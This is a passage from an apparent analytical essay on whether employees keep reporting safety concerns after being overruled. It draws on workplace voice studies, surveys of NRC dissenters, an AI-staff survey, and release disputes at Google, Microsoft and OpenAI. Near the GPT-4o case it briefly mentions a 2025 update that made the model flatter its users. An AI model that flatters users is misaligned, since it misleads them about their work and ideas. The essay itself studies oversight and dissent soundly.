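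In two studies that followed employees over time, Lin and Johnson (2015) found that making suggestions left employees less drained and giving warnings left them more drained. Drained employees tend to speak up less, so people tend to speak up more after making suggestions and less after giving warnings. Other studies found that people feel prouder after making suggestions and more anxious after giving warnings, although encouragement from a manager reduces the anxiety.

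There is less evidence on warnings, and it is not entirely consistent. Starzyk and colleagues (2018) found that people felt better immediately after voicing a concern in a meeting, perhaps because it relieved some tension. Heydarifard and Krasikova (2023) found that employees felt worse by the end of work on days when they gave warnings. A researcher could easily experience both, feeling relieved just after speaking up at a launch meeting and then worse later in the day from worrying about the boss's reaction.

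None of these effects depends on a refusal. Giving a warning may be tiring even when the manager accepts it, so a drop in reporting after an overruled objection could come partly from having objected at all. Having an idea accepted can also cause problems. In one study in the review, employees whose managers assigned them to carry out their own ideas became overloaded and regretted having spoken. In another, people whose ideas had won their manager's support felt that colleagues envied them. A fair test of the effect of being overruled would have to compare objectors who lost with objectors who won, without assuming that the winners were eager to object again.

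The review also gives some support to the worry that rejection damages people's confidence in their own judgment. Liu (2022) found that employees thought less of their own suggestions after their manager rejected them. In a study by Ng and colleagues (2022), people whose co-workers shunned them for speaking up came to think less of their own ideas and of other people's contributions.

The review lists only 12 of the 163 articles under whether the speaker spoke up again. Nieberle and Fladerer add that researchers use "endorsement" for many different responses by managers. That makes it hard to tell whether an employee in a given study got a reasoned refusal, a brush-off or no answer. Lin and Johnson followed people after they had spoken up, not specifically after a refusal, so their results don't show what happens between a refusal and the decision whether to speak up again.

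See and Gogus and their co-authors ran experiments closer to safety reporting. They studied whether people were more likely to correct a co-worker's mistakes and deliberate deceptions after going through a fair procedure, on the theory that people take fair treatment as a sign that the group values them. They found that either fair procedures or goal-setting could make up for a lack of the other. At an AI company, clear responsibility for finding faults might therefore keep some people reporting even when they think the launch process is unfair. But it might work only for faults that staff can fix themselves, because correcting a colleague's error differs from telling an executive to delay a product.

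Some people speak up more after a setback. In *How Do Employees Voice in Adversity?*, a plan for a series of studies, Wang, Luo and Hou (2022) propose that people who mainly want to learn, or to prove their ability, will respond to rejection differently from people who mainly want to avoid looking incompetent. They also criticise King and her co-authors for defining resilience as speaking again, which leaves out how people come to do so.

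They suggest that a persistent employee will work out why the manager refused and adapt. The employee might improve the evidence or join forces with colleagues. They might also offer more suggestions and fewer warnings, because managers find suggestions less threatening. A researcher who switched to suggestions would look resilient by King's measure because they would still contribute ideas at every launch meeting, but the company would no longer hear their concerns.

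### Applying the results to AI staff

The students in King's experiment could not lose a job or shares by annoying an imaginary supervisor, so the experiment probably understates how much fear matters. King's finding that people care more about whether speaking up will work than whether it is safe is therefore one of the least certain to apply to AI developers' staff, although it is consistent with some surveys of why employees stay silent.

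The low stakes also gave the students little reason to persist. A researcher who fears that a model will help someone make a biological weapon may keep objecting long after a student would have lost interest in a bad flyer. The experiments could therefore make overruled staff look either more or less persistent than they are.

Giving a warning is more draining than making a suggestion and more likely to make managers defensive, so results based on marketing ideas probably underestimate how much a refusal discourages people who give warnings. The effect of a kind reply is harder to predict. It might help these people more because they are more anxious, or it might seem insulting if they believe the company is about to do something dangerous.

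King's students had a second chance within days of a single refusal. Their disappointment might have faded over a longer interval, in which case her results are too pessimistic. But a half-hour online session can't include events that take longer to happen, such as a missed promotion or a third refusal. This omission seems more important for staff who work on several launches a year, so the experiments are probably too optimistic about people who are overruled repeatedly.

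King left out 39% of the people she recruited. Those who suggested nothing and those who did not finish the second session both had lower voice efficacy, voice safety, self-esteem and resilience than the people she kept. Dropping them makes the remaining students look more willing to speak than students in general. This matters less when applying the results to overruled objectors, who have also already spoken once, than when applying them to the colleagues who watched.

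The same exclusion may hide some of the benefit of a considerate reply. Among the students King kept, considerate explanations were associated with greater voice safety for those with low resilience but made no difference to those with high resilience. The exclusion removed many of the less resilient students, so it probably removed some of those whom a considerate reply would have helped most.

Students also had nobody to turn to except the supervisor. King's definition of voice excludes whistleblowing to outsiders, and Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed only voice inside organisations. An employee of an AI developer who says nothing at the next launch meeting may have given up or may be talking to a regulator, and these studies would count both as silence.

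Finally, in the experiments, the student's own supervisor supposedly wrote the refusal. At a company such as OpenAI, an executive may make the decision and leave a team leader to announce it. If the team leader is kind about it, staff can probably still feel safe speaking to the team leader. It is less clear why they would feel safe speaking to the executive, or expect the executive to listen next time.

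### What a manager's reply can do

Based on this research, a manager who has to overrule someone should reply politely and show some sign of having taken the person seriously. This takes perhaps ten minutes. The evidence that it keeps people speaking up is suggestive, but the effects are small and mostly concern what people say they intend to do. In the press release, King adds that when managers can't give full reasons because a matter is strategic or confidential, they can explain why. AI companies will often be in that position when an objection concerns a dangerous capability, though this advice goes beyond the four replies that she tested.

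A reply has less effect on voice efficacy, the belief that speaking up can change things, because staff who work on many launches can count how many objections succeed. To maintain that belief, some objections have to succeed, and staff have to know that they did. King suggests that researchers look at whether a person's earlier ideas have generally been accepted.

None of these studies measured whether the manager was right to refuse. King's experiment compared different replies from a supervisor who rejected every idea regardless of its quality. She notes that she did not assess how good the suggestions were, so the experiment did not distinguish considerate refusals of good ideas from considerate refusals of bad ones.

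A researcher might warn her manager that a model's safety tests missed an obvious way to misuse it. If the manager thanks her, explains the commercial pressure with real sympathy, and launches on schedule, she may well report the next problem to the same manager, even though the model is still on the market and the gap in its tests hasn't been fixed.

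## Surveys of people who dissented, in public agencies and in AI companies

Unlike King's students, people who object at work have pay and promotions to lose. Dissenters at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, are an unusually well-documented group. The NRC has two formal written procedures in which staff record disagreement with a decision and receive a reasoned reply, and it has surveyed people who used them. Like AI safety researchers, NRC staff are often technical experts arguing about unlikely disasters. However, they are civil servants, many have a union, and their employer has no product to launch.

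### How the two NRC procedures work

Before the NRC issues a document, it circulates the draft for agreement, or "concurrence". Under the non-concurrence process, an employee who helped write or review the draft can refuse to concur and fill in a form that explains the objection and how the problem might affect the agency's mission. The form triggers a formal written response, according to *Chillin’ at the NRC* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The manager who signs the document would normally wait for the agency to evaluate the objection, but can sign first for a "compelling reason".

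An employee who is unhappy with the response can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), which contests a position the agency has already established. Staff can also file one without having used the first procedure. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the steps as they then stood:

1. The employee submits the objection by email, either openly or through a surrogate who keeps their name secret.
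2. The programme's manager checks that it disputes a final decision, and that the employee has tried to settle the matter informally or explained why not.
3. The agency forms a panel of at least three people, from outside the chain of command where feasible. One should come from a list that the employee supplies.
4. The panel gets everyone to agree on a summary of the issues, reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
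5. A senior manager, usually an office director or regional administrator, reads the report and decides.
6. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, whose decision is final.

In 2019 an employee appealed after their dissent about reactor fuel failed, and the appeal led the NRC to clarify its policies and change some of its processes.

The procedure is slow, though. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. An internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), recommended letting managers skip the panel when an objection repeats an old one without new information. The agency revised the programme again in March 2026 to speed up cases, according to *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026), so some of the steps above may have changed.

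The non-concurrence process is the closer parallel for someone who objects to an AI release, because it comes before the decision. An AI company might well have replaced a model before a 200-day review of its launch ended.

### What the dissenters reported

In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) surveyed employees who had filed non-concurrences since 2007, and the results became public the next year after a senator cited them at a hearing. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* reports that 75% said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought managers had passed them over for promotion, and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

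These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of replies, which Government Executive does not give. The NRC later produced a longer study of reprisals. When it released the study in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), it blacked out the response rates and the results for people who had dissented, arguing that the groups were so small that the figures could identify someone.

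At least 19 people must have answered the question about full consideration, because no smaller group can produce a figure that rounds to 32%. But the four figures about harm would all fit a group of only eight, six of whom reported poor reviews. If people who had suffered no harm skipped those questions, fewer than a third of all respondents may have reported a poor review. If everyone answered every question, at least 56 people replied, and 75% of them reported a poor review. Both are possible, so the 75% figure, the most quoted one about NRC dissenters, is a weak basis for estimating how often dissenters suffer harm.

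The survey of people who had filed DPOs was much more positive. NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said the agency had treated them fairly, and seven said it had fully considered their views. Six had received an award. If none of the three who did not reply felt their views were fully considered, the share who did would be 58% instead of 78%. Filers who had quit were not surveyed, and any who left in disgust would presumably have given worse answers.

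A second round of surveys covered cases that closed between 2014 and 2016. POGO reports that 100% of the DPO filers who replied said they had suffered negative consequences, but there may have been very few of them. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reproduces an unredacted page leaked to the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Lochbaum worked. The page's 2013 percentages, such as 11% and 22%, are consistent with nine replies. For 2016, every answer is either 0% or 100%, which Lochbaum concedes a single person could have produced. He adds that more than one filer told him privately that they had reported harm in the survey. Even so, the rise to 100% is not good evidence that the agency had begun to treat dissenters worse.

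The NRC says it surveyed dissenters to gather feedback and that nobody should generalise from the results. This is fair, but it means that after decades of running these procedures, the agency had no reliable estimate of how its dissenters fared.

### Fear, complaints and proof

Surveys of all NRC staff are more reliable because nearly 80% typically respond, according to Lochbaum. But they mostly measure the reputation of the dissent procedures, since few respondents have used one. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed about 15 non-concurrences and three DPOs a year.

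In the 2015 survey, about 62% of staff said they would be willing to use one of the procedures and about 15% said they would not. Of those who would not, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, or about 12% of all staff. About a third thought that using the procedures harmed people's careers, and about half did not know. Among staff who left between January 2014 and March 2017 and answered an exit survey, 7% said that fear of reprisal had influenced their decision to leave.

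Very few people made formal complaints. The NRC's reprisal study found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years in other offices' records. The number is uncertain because nobody kept a central record and several offices could have counted the same complaint. It is also a poor measure of how much retaliation took place, because employees who fear retaliation for raising a safety concern may also fear it for complaining, and the inspector general could refer a complaint to the same managers it was about.

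Proof of retaliation is even rarer. In 2010 the inspector general found several employees whose performance scores had fallen immediately after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the cause. Their work might have got worse, or a dispute with a manager might have led to both the objection and the lower score. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to compare the dissenters with similar colleagues who had not objected, and even that might not settle an individual case.

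Whether people report concerns again depends more on whether they believe they were punished for objecting than on whether that can be proved. An employee who wrongly blames a cancelled training course on an earlier objection has the same reason to keep quiet next time as one who is right. Conversely, a dissenter whose manager leaves them off a promotion list may never find out and carry on objecting. These surveys may therefore overstate or understate how much retaliation took place, but they are a reasonable way to measure discouragement if enough people answer.

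Lochbaum argues that the NRC fails its own standards. The agency has historically held that a nuclear plant may need attention from management when 20% or more of its workers fear retaliation, and about 20% of the NRC's own staff thought that speaking up could bring reprisals. The NRC's study defines a "chilled work environment" as one in which several people come to believe that management discourages concerns or punishes those who raise them. According to the study, the data do not conclusively show such an environment at the NRC, but Lochbaum seems right that the agency meets the definition, though many large organisations probably would too.

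The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although most of the improvement came before 2009.

The best-known study of what happens to corporate whistleblowers, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), is larger and covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These employees had exposed alleged fraud, often doing the company great damage. Someone who loses an internal argument about a launch date has done much less to provoke an employer, so the 82% figure is a poor guide to what that person should expect.

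### Dissent channels at other agencies

POGO compared the NRC's procedures with those of five other federal bodies. It mainly distinguished channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from channels that require the agency to resolve it.

| Agency | What should follow a dissent, as of 2020 |
|---|---|
| State Department | A reply, usually within 60 days, which may not address the argument |
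| US Agency for International Development | An acknowledgement within four working days and a substantive reply within 30 days |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A panel review, a decision and an appeal |
| Department of Energy | A panel review, after which a manager needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's advice |
| NASA | A joint document setting out both positions, a decision, and appeals as far as the head of the agency |
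| Food and Drug Administration's drug centre | Appeals up through management, then an advisory panel |

Some of these rules would suit a release decision. NASA staff can dissent before a decision is final, and the agency usually puts the decision on hold. Managers can still go ahead, but must acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. At the Department of Energy, a manager who rejects the panel's advice has to persuade someone more senior. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can decline a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group without telling the group why.

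POGO found that staff seldom used most of the channels, and that many employees considered them a waste of time or feared retaliation. Some former senior officials offered another explanation: people who can speak freely to their bosses don't need a special channel. Both explanations could be true in different offices. If a company reports no formal objections to its releases, its staff might therefore be raising concerns openly with their managers, or they might be afraid to object.

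Its report also includes two State Department cases in which an official body confirmed retaliation. In 1978 a board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia who was pushed into retirement. The board removed poor ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s the department's inspector general found that the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, had retaliated against two subordinates who had dissented from her decision to grant a visa. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job. Colleagues who followed these cases could have concluded that officials who retaliate may face little punishment even when the dissenter's complaint succeeds.

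### Whether people object again

In the surveys described so far, dissenters reported how the agency had treated them. The surveys did not establish whether people whose objections were overruled were less willing to object the next time.

Harrison's review for the NRC comes closest to answering whether people report concerns again after being overruled. He and his colleagues collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments. Harrison argues that a bad experience can deter people from objecting again in two ways. Some stop trusting the procedure to reach an appropriate decision (low voice efficacy), and others expect to suffer for using it (low voice safety). He also warns that colleagues who hear about the experience may keep their own concerns to themselves, as Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts.

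His interviews suggest that the procedures' effectiveness matters a great deal. How reluctant people were to use them seemed to depend on how bad they expected the experience to be, and a main reason they expected a bad experience was that they believed the procedures did not work. People who had filed objections mostly complained about effectiveness, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about the time they took.

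This appears to conflict with the 2015 survey, in which most of the unwilling staff cited negative consequences. The difference may arise because people who have never filed an objection think mainly about the penalty, while people who have filed one know whether it changed anything. If so, a promise not to retaliate would encourage first-time objectors more than it would encourage people the agency had already overruled. Harrison did not test this or report how many unsuccessful filers objected again.

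The NRC could probably produce such a count. Its tracking system records who took which role in each case, so it could compare later filings by people whose objections succeeded with those by people whose objections failed. The numbers would be small, since there are only around 18 cases a year. The count would also miss people who went back to raising concerns informally, which is how the NRC prefers people to start.

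Some people do persist. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist, filed three DPOs. He wrote in 2017 that he had been left out of projects and working groups on which he was the agency's expert, and he retired the following year. POGO reports his account but no finding that his dissent was the cause.

Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat, used the State Department's Dissent Channel to challenge American political strategy in Iraq. He does not recall receiving a formal response, and heard only much later that his memo had some merit. He went on to advise a colleague not to use the channel unless this was "the issue of her career", because someone who used it several times could easily look disloyal or unmanageable. If staff think they can safely make only one formal objection, they will save it for something very serious, and may not object again after being overruled.

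Some dissenters consider taking their objection outside the agency. Thomas Boyatt led the State Department's work on Cyprus in 1974 and objected to American policy before and during the crisis there. He chose not to take his memo to Congress or the press because he thought this would turn managers against his dissent and later ones. After retiring, he wrote that the decision had haunted him. Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, believed the agency was ignoring a report on the danger a dam failure posed to a reactor, and he sent the report to congressional offices. The NRC's inspector general referred him for criminal prosecution, but the prosecutor declined to bring a case. Criscione was still at the agency in 2020.

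### Surveying AI companies

Asking AI staff these questions is harder, because no outsider has a list of the people who objected to a release. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core questions take about five minutes and the extended set about ten. Participants can also book an interview.

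The survey asks whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist to disclose them. AIWI says it will publish a report but won't compare or rank the companies, so that respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse. Every question is optional, including where the respondent works.

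This makes it difficult to know who is answering, so AIWI uses four checks. It recruits through routes that give some indication of who a person is and where they work, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses afterwards. These checks should catch many casual impostors, but they would do less to stop a former employee with a grudge or a current one who wanted to make the company look good.

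Stronger checks might put off the people whose answers matter most. Someone who has lost an argument about a launch may be one of only a few people who know the details, so giving those details could identify them even if the survey software records nothing. AIWI advises people not to take the survey on a work device. It advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on survey completion to detect false responses. It may mean only that it does not collect identifying metadata, but a nervous employee could reasonably want AIWI to say so explicitly.

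The larger problem is that the people who choose to reply may not be representative. Suppose AI companies have overruled 100 people, and 30 of them have become less willing to report concerns. If 40% of the discouraged people take the survey because they are angry, but only 10% of the others do, the survey will receive 19 replies, 63% of them from discouraged people. If the discouraged people are instead too frightened or too cynical to take part, and the two response rates are reversed, they will account for only 10% of replies, although the true figure is still 30%. Surveying more people would not correct this bias if the response rates stayed the same.

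AIWI invites employees to take its survey, so it may miss people who resigned after being overruled, just as the NRC's survey of DPO filers missed former staff. A survey that recruited mainly through whistleblower groups would probably over-represent people who had left or were about to. A fair picture would need both current and former staff, with separate results for each.

### What to ask people who were overruled

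"Would you raise a safety concern?" is a poor question for this purpose. It mixes people who have lost an argument with people who have never had one, and it asks about intentions, which hardly predicted behaviour in King's experiment. A better survey would ask about a sequence of events:

1. In the past two years, did you object to a release, and did the objection reach someone who could change the decision?
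2. Did the decision change, and did anyone explain the outcome to you?
3. Have you since had another concern that you considered at least as serious?
4. What did you do about the most recent one, and if you kept it to yourself, why?

The third question, whether the person later had another serious concern, is easy to leave out, but omitting it could hide the whole effect of losing. In a hypothetical survey, 40 people had objections that failed and 40 had objections that succeeded. Of those whose objections failed, 25 later had another serious concern and 15 reported it. Of those whose objections succeeded, 20 had one and 16 reported it. As a share of everyone in each group, 38% and 40% reported again, so losing would appear to make almost no difference. Among people who had another concern to report, the figures are 60% and 80%.

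The two groups may still have differed from the start. Surveying the same people every year, and linking each person's answers with a code only they know, would show whether their willingness to report fell after a refusal or had always been low.

The fourth question should offer reporting outside the company as an answer, and it should let people choose both fear and futility as reasons for silence, since many will have felt both.

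Even a well-designed survey would need about 80 people with a later concern in each group to reliably detect a difference between 60% and 80%, or around 290 objectors in total at the rates in this example. A single AI company may not have that many. Researchers could combine data from several companies, but they would have to publish the results without identifying anyone, and a breakdown by company could easily leave groups as small as the NRC's nine.

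## Documented cases of AI staff who objected to a particular release

The most direct evidence about AI developers comes from a few disputes that became public. Five are documented well enough to trace at least part of what happened. They concern Google's Bard chatbot, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot Designer image generator, OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and the "adult mode" that OpenAI planned for ChatGPT. Much of the detail comes from unnamed employees, and the companies dispute some of it.

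| Release | Who objected, and how | Answer | What they did next | What happened to them | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Two risk reviewers, in a formal evaluation; other staff, in an internal message group | Their director reportedly removed the advice to block the launch, and Google went ahead | Unknown for the reviewers; other staff spoke to reporters | Unknown for the reviewers | Senior leaders approved a limited experiment with safeguards |
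| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Ethicists and other staff, in internal documents | Microsoft launched it | The ethics team documented further concerns | Microsoft laid off the team in March 2023 | Experts from across Microsoft worked on Bing, and hundreds of staff still work on ethics |
| Copilot Designer, already available in 2023 | Shane Jones, an engineer, to Microsoft's responsible AI office and product executives | Microsoft sent him to OpenAI and, he says, refused to withdraw the tool | Wrote to OpenAI's board, lawmakers, a regulator and Microsoft's board | Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete a public letter; he still worked there in March 2024 | It had recommended its internal reporting channels |
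| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Members of the safety team; channel unclear | OpenAI kept to its launch date | Some people spoke anonymously to the press | Unknown | It did not cut corners, though the launch was stressful |
| Adult mode, planned for early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, inside the company | OpenAI kept the plan at the time | Unknown | OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 | Her departure had nothing to do with concerns she raised |

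### Google's Bard

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senior leaders had declared a "code red" in December. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told executives on its technology review council that the chief executive was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that Walker had asked the executives at that meeting, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain their safety standards, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation from April 2023 republished by Communications Today.

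In December, Gennai also told her group that it might have to accept lower scores on some of the measures Google used to judge whether a product was ready to launch. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. This comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), the text of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

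In February, a Google employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Other employees who tested Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team formally objected to Bard's release by submitting a risk evaluation that recommended blocking it. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the evaluation. She also said reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment.

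These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A manager can add risks to a list while rating the existing ones as less severe, and the reviewers may have thought she was playing down a danger when she thought she was correcting an assumption. In her quoted replies, she explains why she thought the recommendation did not belong there, and she does not deny taking it out.

Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She told Business Insider (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023) that she had passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. If the recommendation was no longer in the analysis by then, those leaders may have read a longer list of risks without learning that the two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Gennai, the reviewers' director, clearly overruled them, but it is uncertain whether their objection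 reached the leaders who, by her account, made the decision.

Google says it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. If so, the objectors influenced how the company launched Bard, though not whether it did. Learning which limits came from their warnings might have encouraged them, but neither investigation mentions Google telling them. Thousands of people had read a plea not to launch Bard and then saw Google launch it.

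The evidence about morale is worrying but hard to interpret. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. They said managers had told people responsible for safety not to get in the way of new AI products, and several employees thought new mailing list rules were a way to police speech. This sounds like low voice efficacy, and it fits Morrison and Milliken's prediction that a visible refusal discourages other employees as well as the person who objected.

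However, Google's ethics staff had other reasons to be discouraged. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over their research. In January 2023 it laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team. Some employees told Bloomberg that they thought Google had tested its products enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg's article appeared a month after the launch, so it can't show whether staff reported fewer concerns in the following year.

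Google had previously decided some of these arguments in favor of caution. It announced a similar chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. Employees who remembered that decision had reason to think an objection to Bard might succeed. Folger's theory predicts that they would resent being overruled more than employees who had never seen the company hold back a product. They might also have concluded that Google listened to safety objections only when it had no competitor to catch up with.

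### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

The Bing case is the clearest example of a group that objected, was overruled, stayed and raised concerns again. About nine months before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology behind it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some later argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up.

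Three people involved told the Times that ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that key people had access to the training data and that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. Her reply suggests that Microsoft addressed at least part of the concern about false answers, though not necessarily because of the objectors.

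Meanwhile, Microsoft was breaking up Ethics and Society, one of its largest ethics teams. It moved most of the members to other groups in October 2022. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and in December an executive assured them that their work was still vital. After the launch, the team documented more concerns, including that users might become dependent on the chatbot or believe it was human. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March.

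The dates don't strongly support the idea that Microsoft laid off the team for continuing to raise concerns. Microsoft had started dismantling the team months before the launch, so the team's last set of concerns can't have caused the whole process. The earlier documents might have contributed, but Communications Today gives no evidence of a link. Colleagues may still have seen the layoffs as punishment, since they saw Microsoft lay off people who had kept raising concerns, three months after an executive had told them how much the company needed them.

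The team's persistence is also weaker evidence about voluntary reporting than it seems, because finding problems was the team's job and staying silent would have meant neglecting it. Gogus and colleagues' experiments suggested that clear goals can partly make up for an unfair process, and something similar may have happened here. An engineer with no duty to review the chatbot might have stopped after the first refusal.

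It is also not certain that the same people objected twice. Most of the team had moved by the time of the launch, and the first warnings had come from other employees as well as the team. The Times describes what groups did, so it is weaker evidence about individuals. The published account would look much the same if four out of five objectors had given up and one had written the later documents.

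### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, is the best-documented individual. In November 2023 he began testing Copilot Designer, an image generator that Microsoft had built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found that it sometimes added harmful content that nobody had asked for. For example, the prompt "car accident" tended to produce some images that included a sexually objectified woman.

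Unlike most disagreements about a launch, Jones's objection was easy for other people to check. The broadcaster CNBC successfully repeated his tests (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Jones also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT used the same OpenAI model but already had safeguards that prevented many of these problems. If he was right, Microsoft did not need a scientific advance to fix them. However, he was objecting to a product that was already available, and withdrawing a product usually costs a company more than delaying one.

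Over about four months, he took the following steps:

1. He reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives responsible for the image generator. Microsoft told him to report the problem to OpenAI, and he did.
2. On 14 December 2023 he published a letter on LinkedIn that urged the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to suspend DALL-E 3. He told Microsoft about it. His manager then told him that the legal department demanded he delete it, which he "reluctantly did".
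3. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. He told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if necessary.
4. In February he met Senate staff.
5. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's own board.

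O'Brien (2024) reports most of this sequence in the Associated Press story *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. A longer version, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, adds that Jones asked Microsoft's board for an independent investigation.

Microsoft sent Jones to OpenAI, which was an unusual way to refuse him. This made some sense because Jones accepted that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but Microsoft controlled Copilot Designer and could have added safeguards or withdrawn it without OpenAI's help. Jones had no position at OpenAI, and CNN reports that he never learned whether Microsoft had passed his letter to its board. As more companies build products on each other's models, more objectors may find that each company considers their concern the other's responsibility.

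Jones told the FTC that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to remove the tool until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had "refused that recommendation", according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones could reasonably think he had already done so, since he had told the office responsible for AI ethics. Microsoft may have meant a more formal channel, in which case an employee who gets no useful answer from the obvious office might never learn that the company doesn't count telling that office as a report.

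AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, suggests that this confusion is common. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand the internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their work life harder. One respondent to AIWI's survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. These findings are only a rough guide because people chose whether to talk to AIWI.

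The outside reports seem to have had some effect. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) describes changes that CNBC had found by 8 March, two days after the letters. The tool now blocked some of the prompts that had produced offensive pictures, as well as requests for images of children playing assassins with assault rifles. It still produced images of violent car crashes. The timing makes it more likely that Microsoft was responding to publicity than that it was already working on these filters. The FTC is less likely to have been responsible, because it had only just received his letter and had said nothing except to confirm receipt.

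Jones's behaviour fits the earlier inequality, in which a refusal can make an outside report the better option. It also shows that inside and outside reports aren't always alternatives. He wrote to Microsoft's board and the FTC on the same day, presumably because each letter made the other harder to ignore. He complied with the demand to delete his LinkedIn letter, but kept objecting and described the demand in his next letters.

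The demand for deletion may have made matters worse for Microsoft, because Jones could then also tell lawmakers that the company had tried to keep his complaint about the product from the public. Microsoft may have had a legitimate reason to remove a description of a weakness that people could exploit, but the reports do not give one.

### GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date. Three people described this anonymously because they feared retaliation. One complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

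A member of the preparedness team, who also asked not to be named, told the Post that the tests had taken a single week. This person said a week was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and that the team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff. The main disagreement was therefore about whether a short test was good enough, which an outsider could not judge without seeing the tests.

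OpenAI made a release decision when it kept the date, but it is less certain that it overruled anyone's objection. The Post's account shows that some staff were unhappy, but not that any of them asked someone with authority for more time and was refused. People who see invitations to a launch party may assume the date is fixed and never ask. The company would then have no record of an objection, although several staff thought the tests were too short.

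If the staff had asked for a delay and been refused, their interviews with the Post would be an example of overruled objectors raising their concerns again, this time outside the company. If they had never asked, the interviews would show people skipping an internal objection that they expected to fail. The second possibility would be worse for OpenAI, because replying more considerately to objections would not fix the problem. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is better documented, because OpenAI published a review of what had gone wrong.

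### OpenAI's "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for "verified adults", according to The American Bazaar. People soon called the feature "adult mode". Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that she had also raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation.

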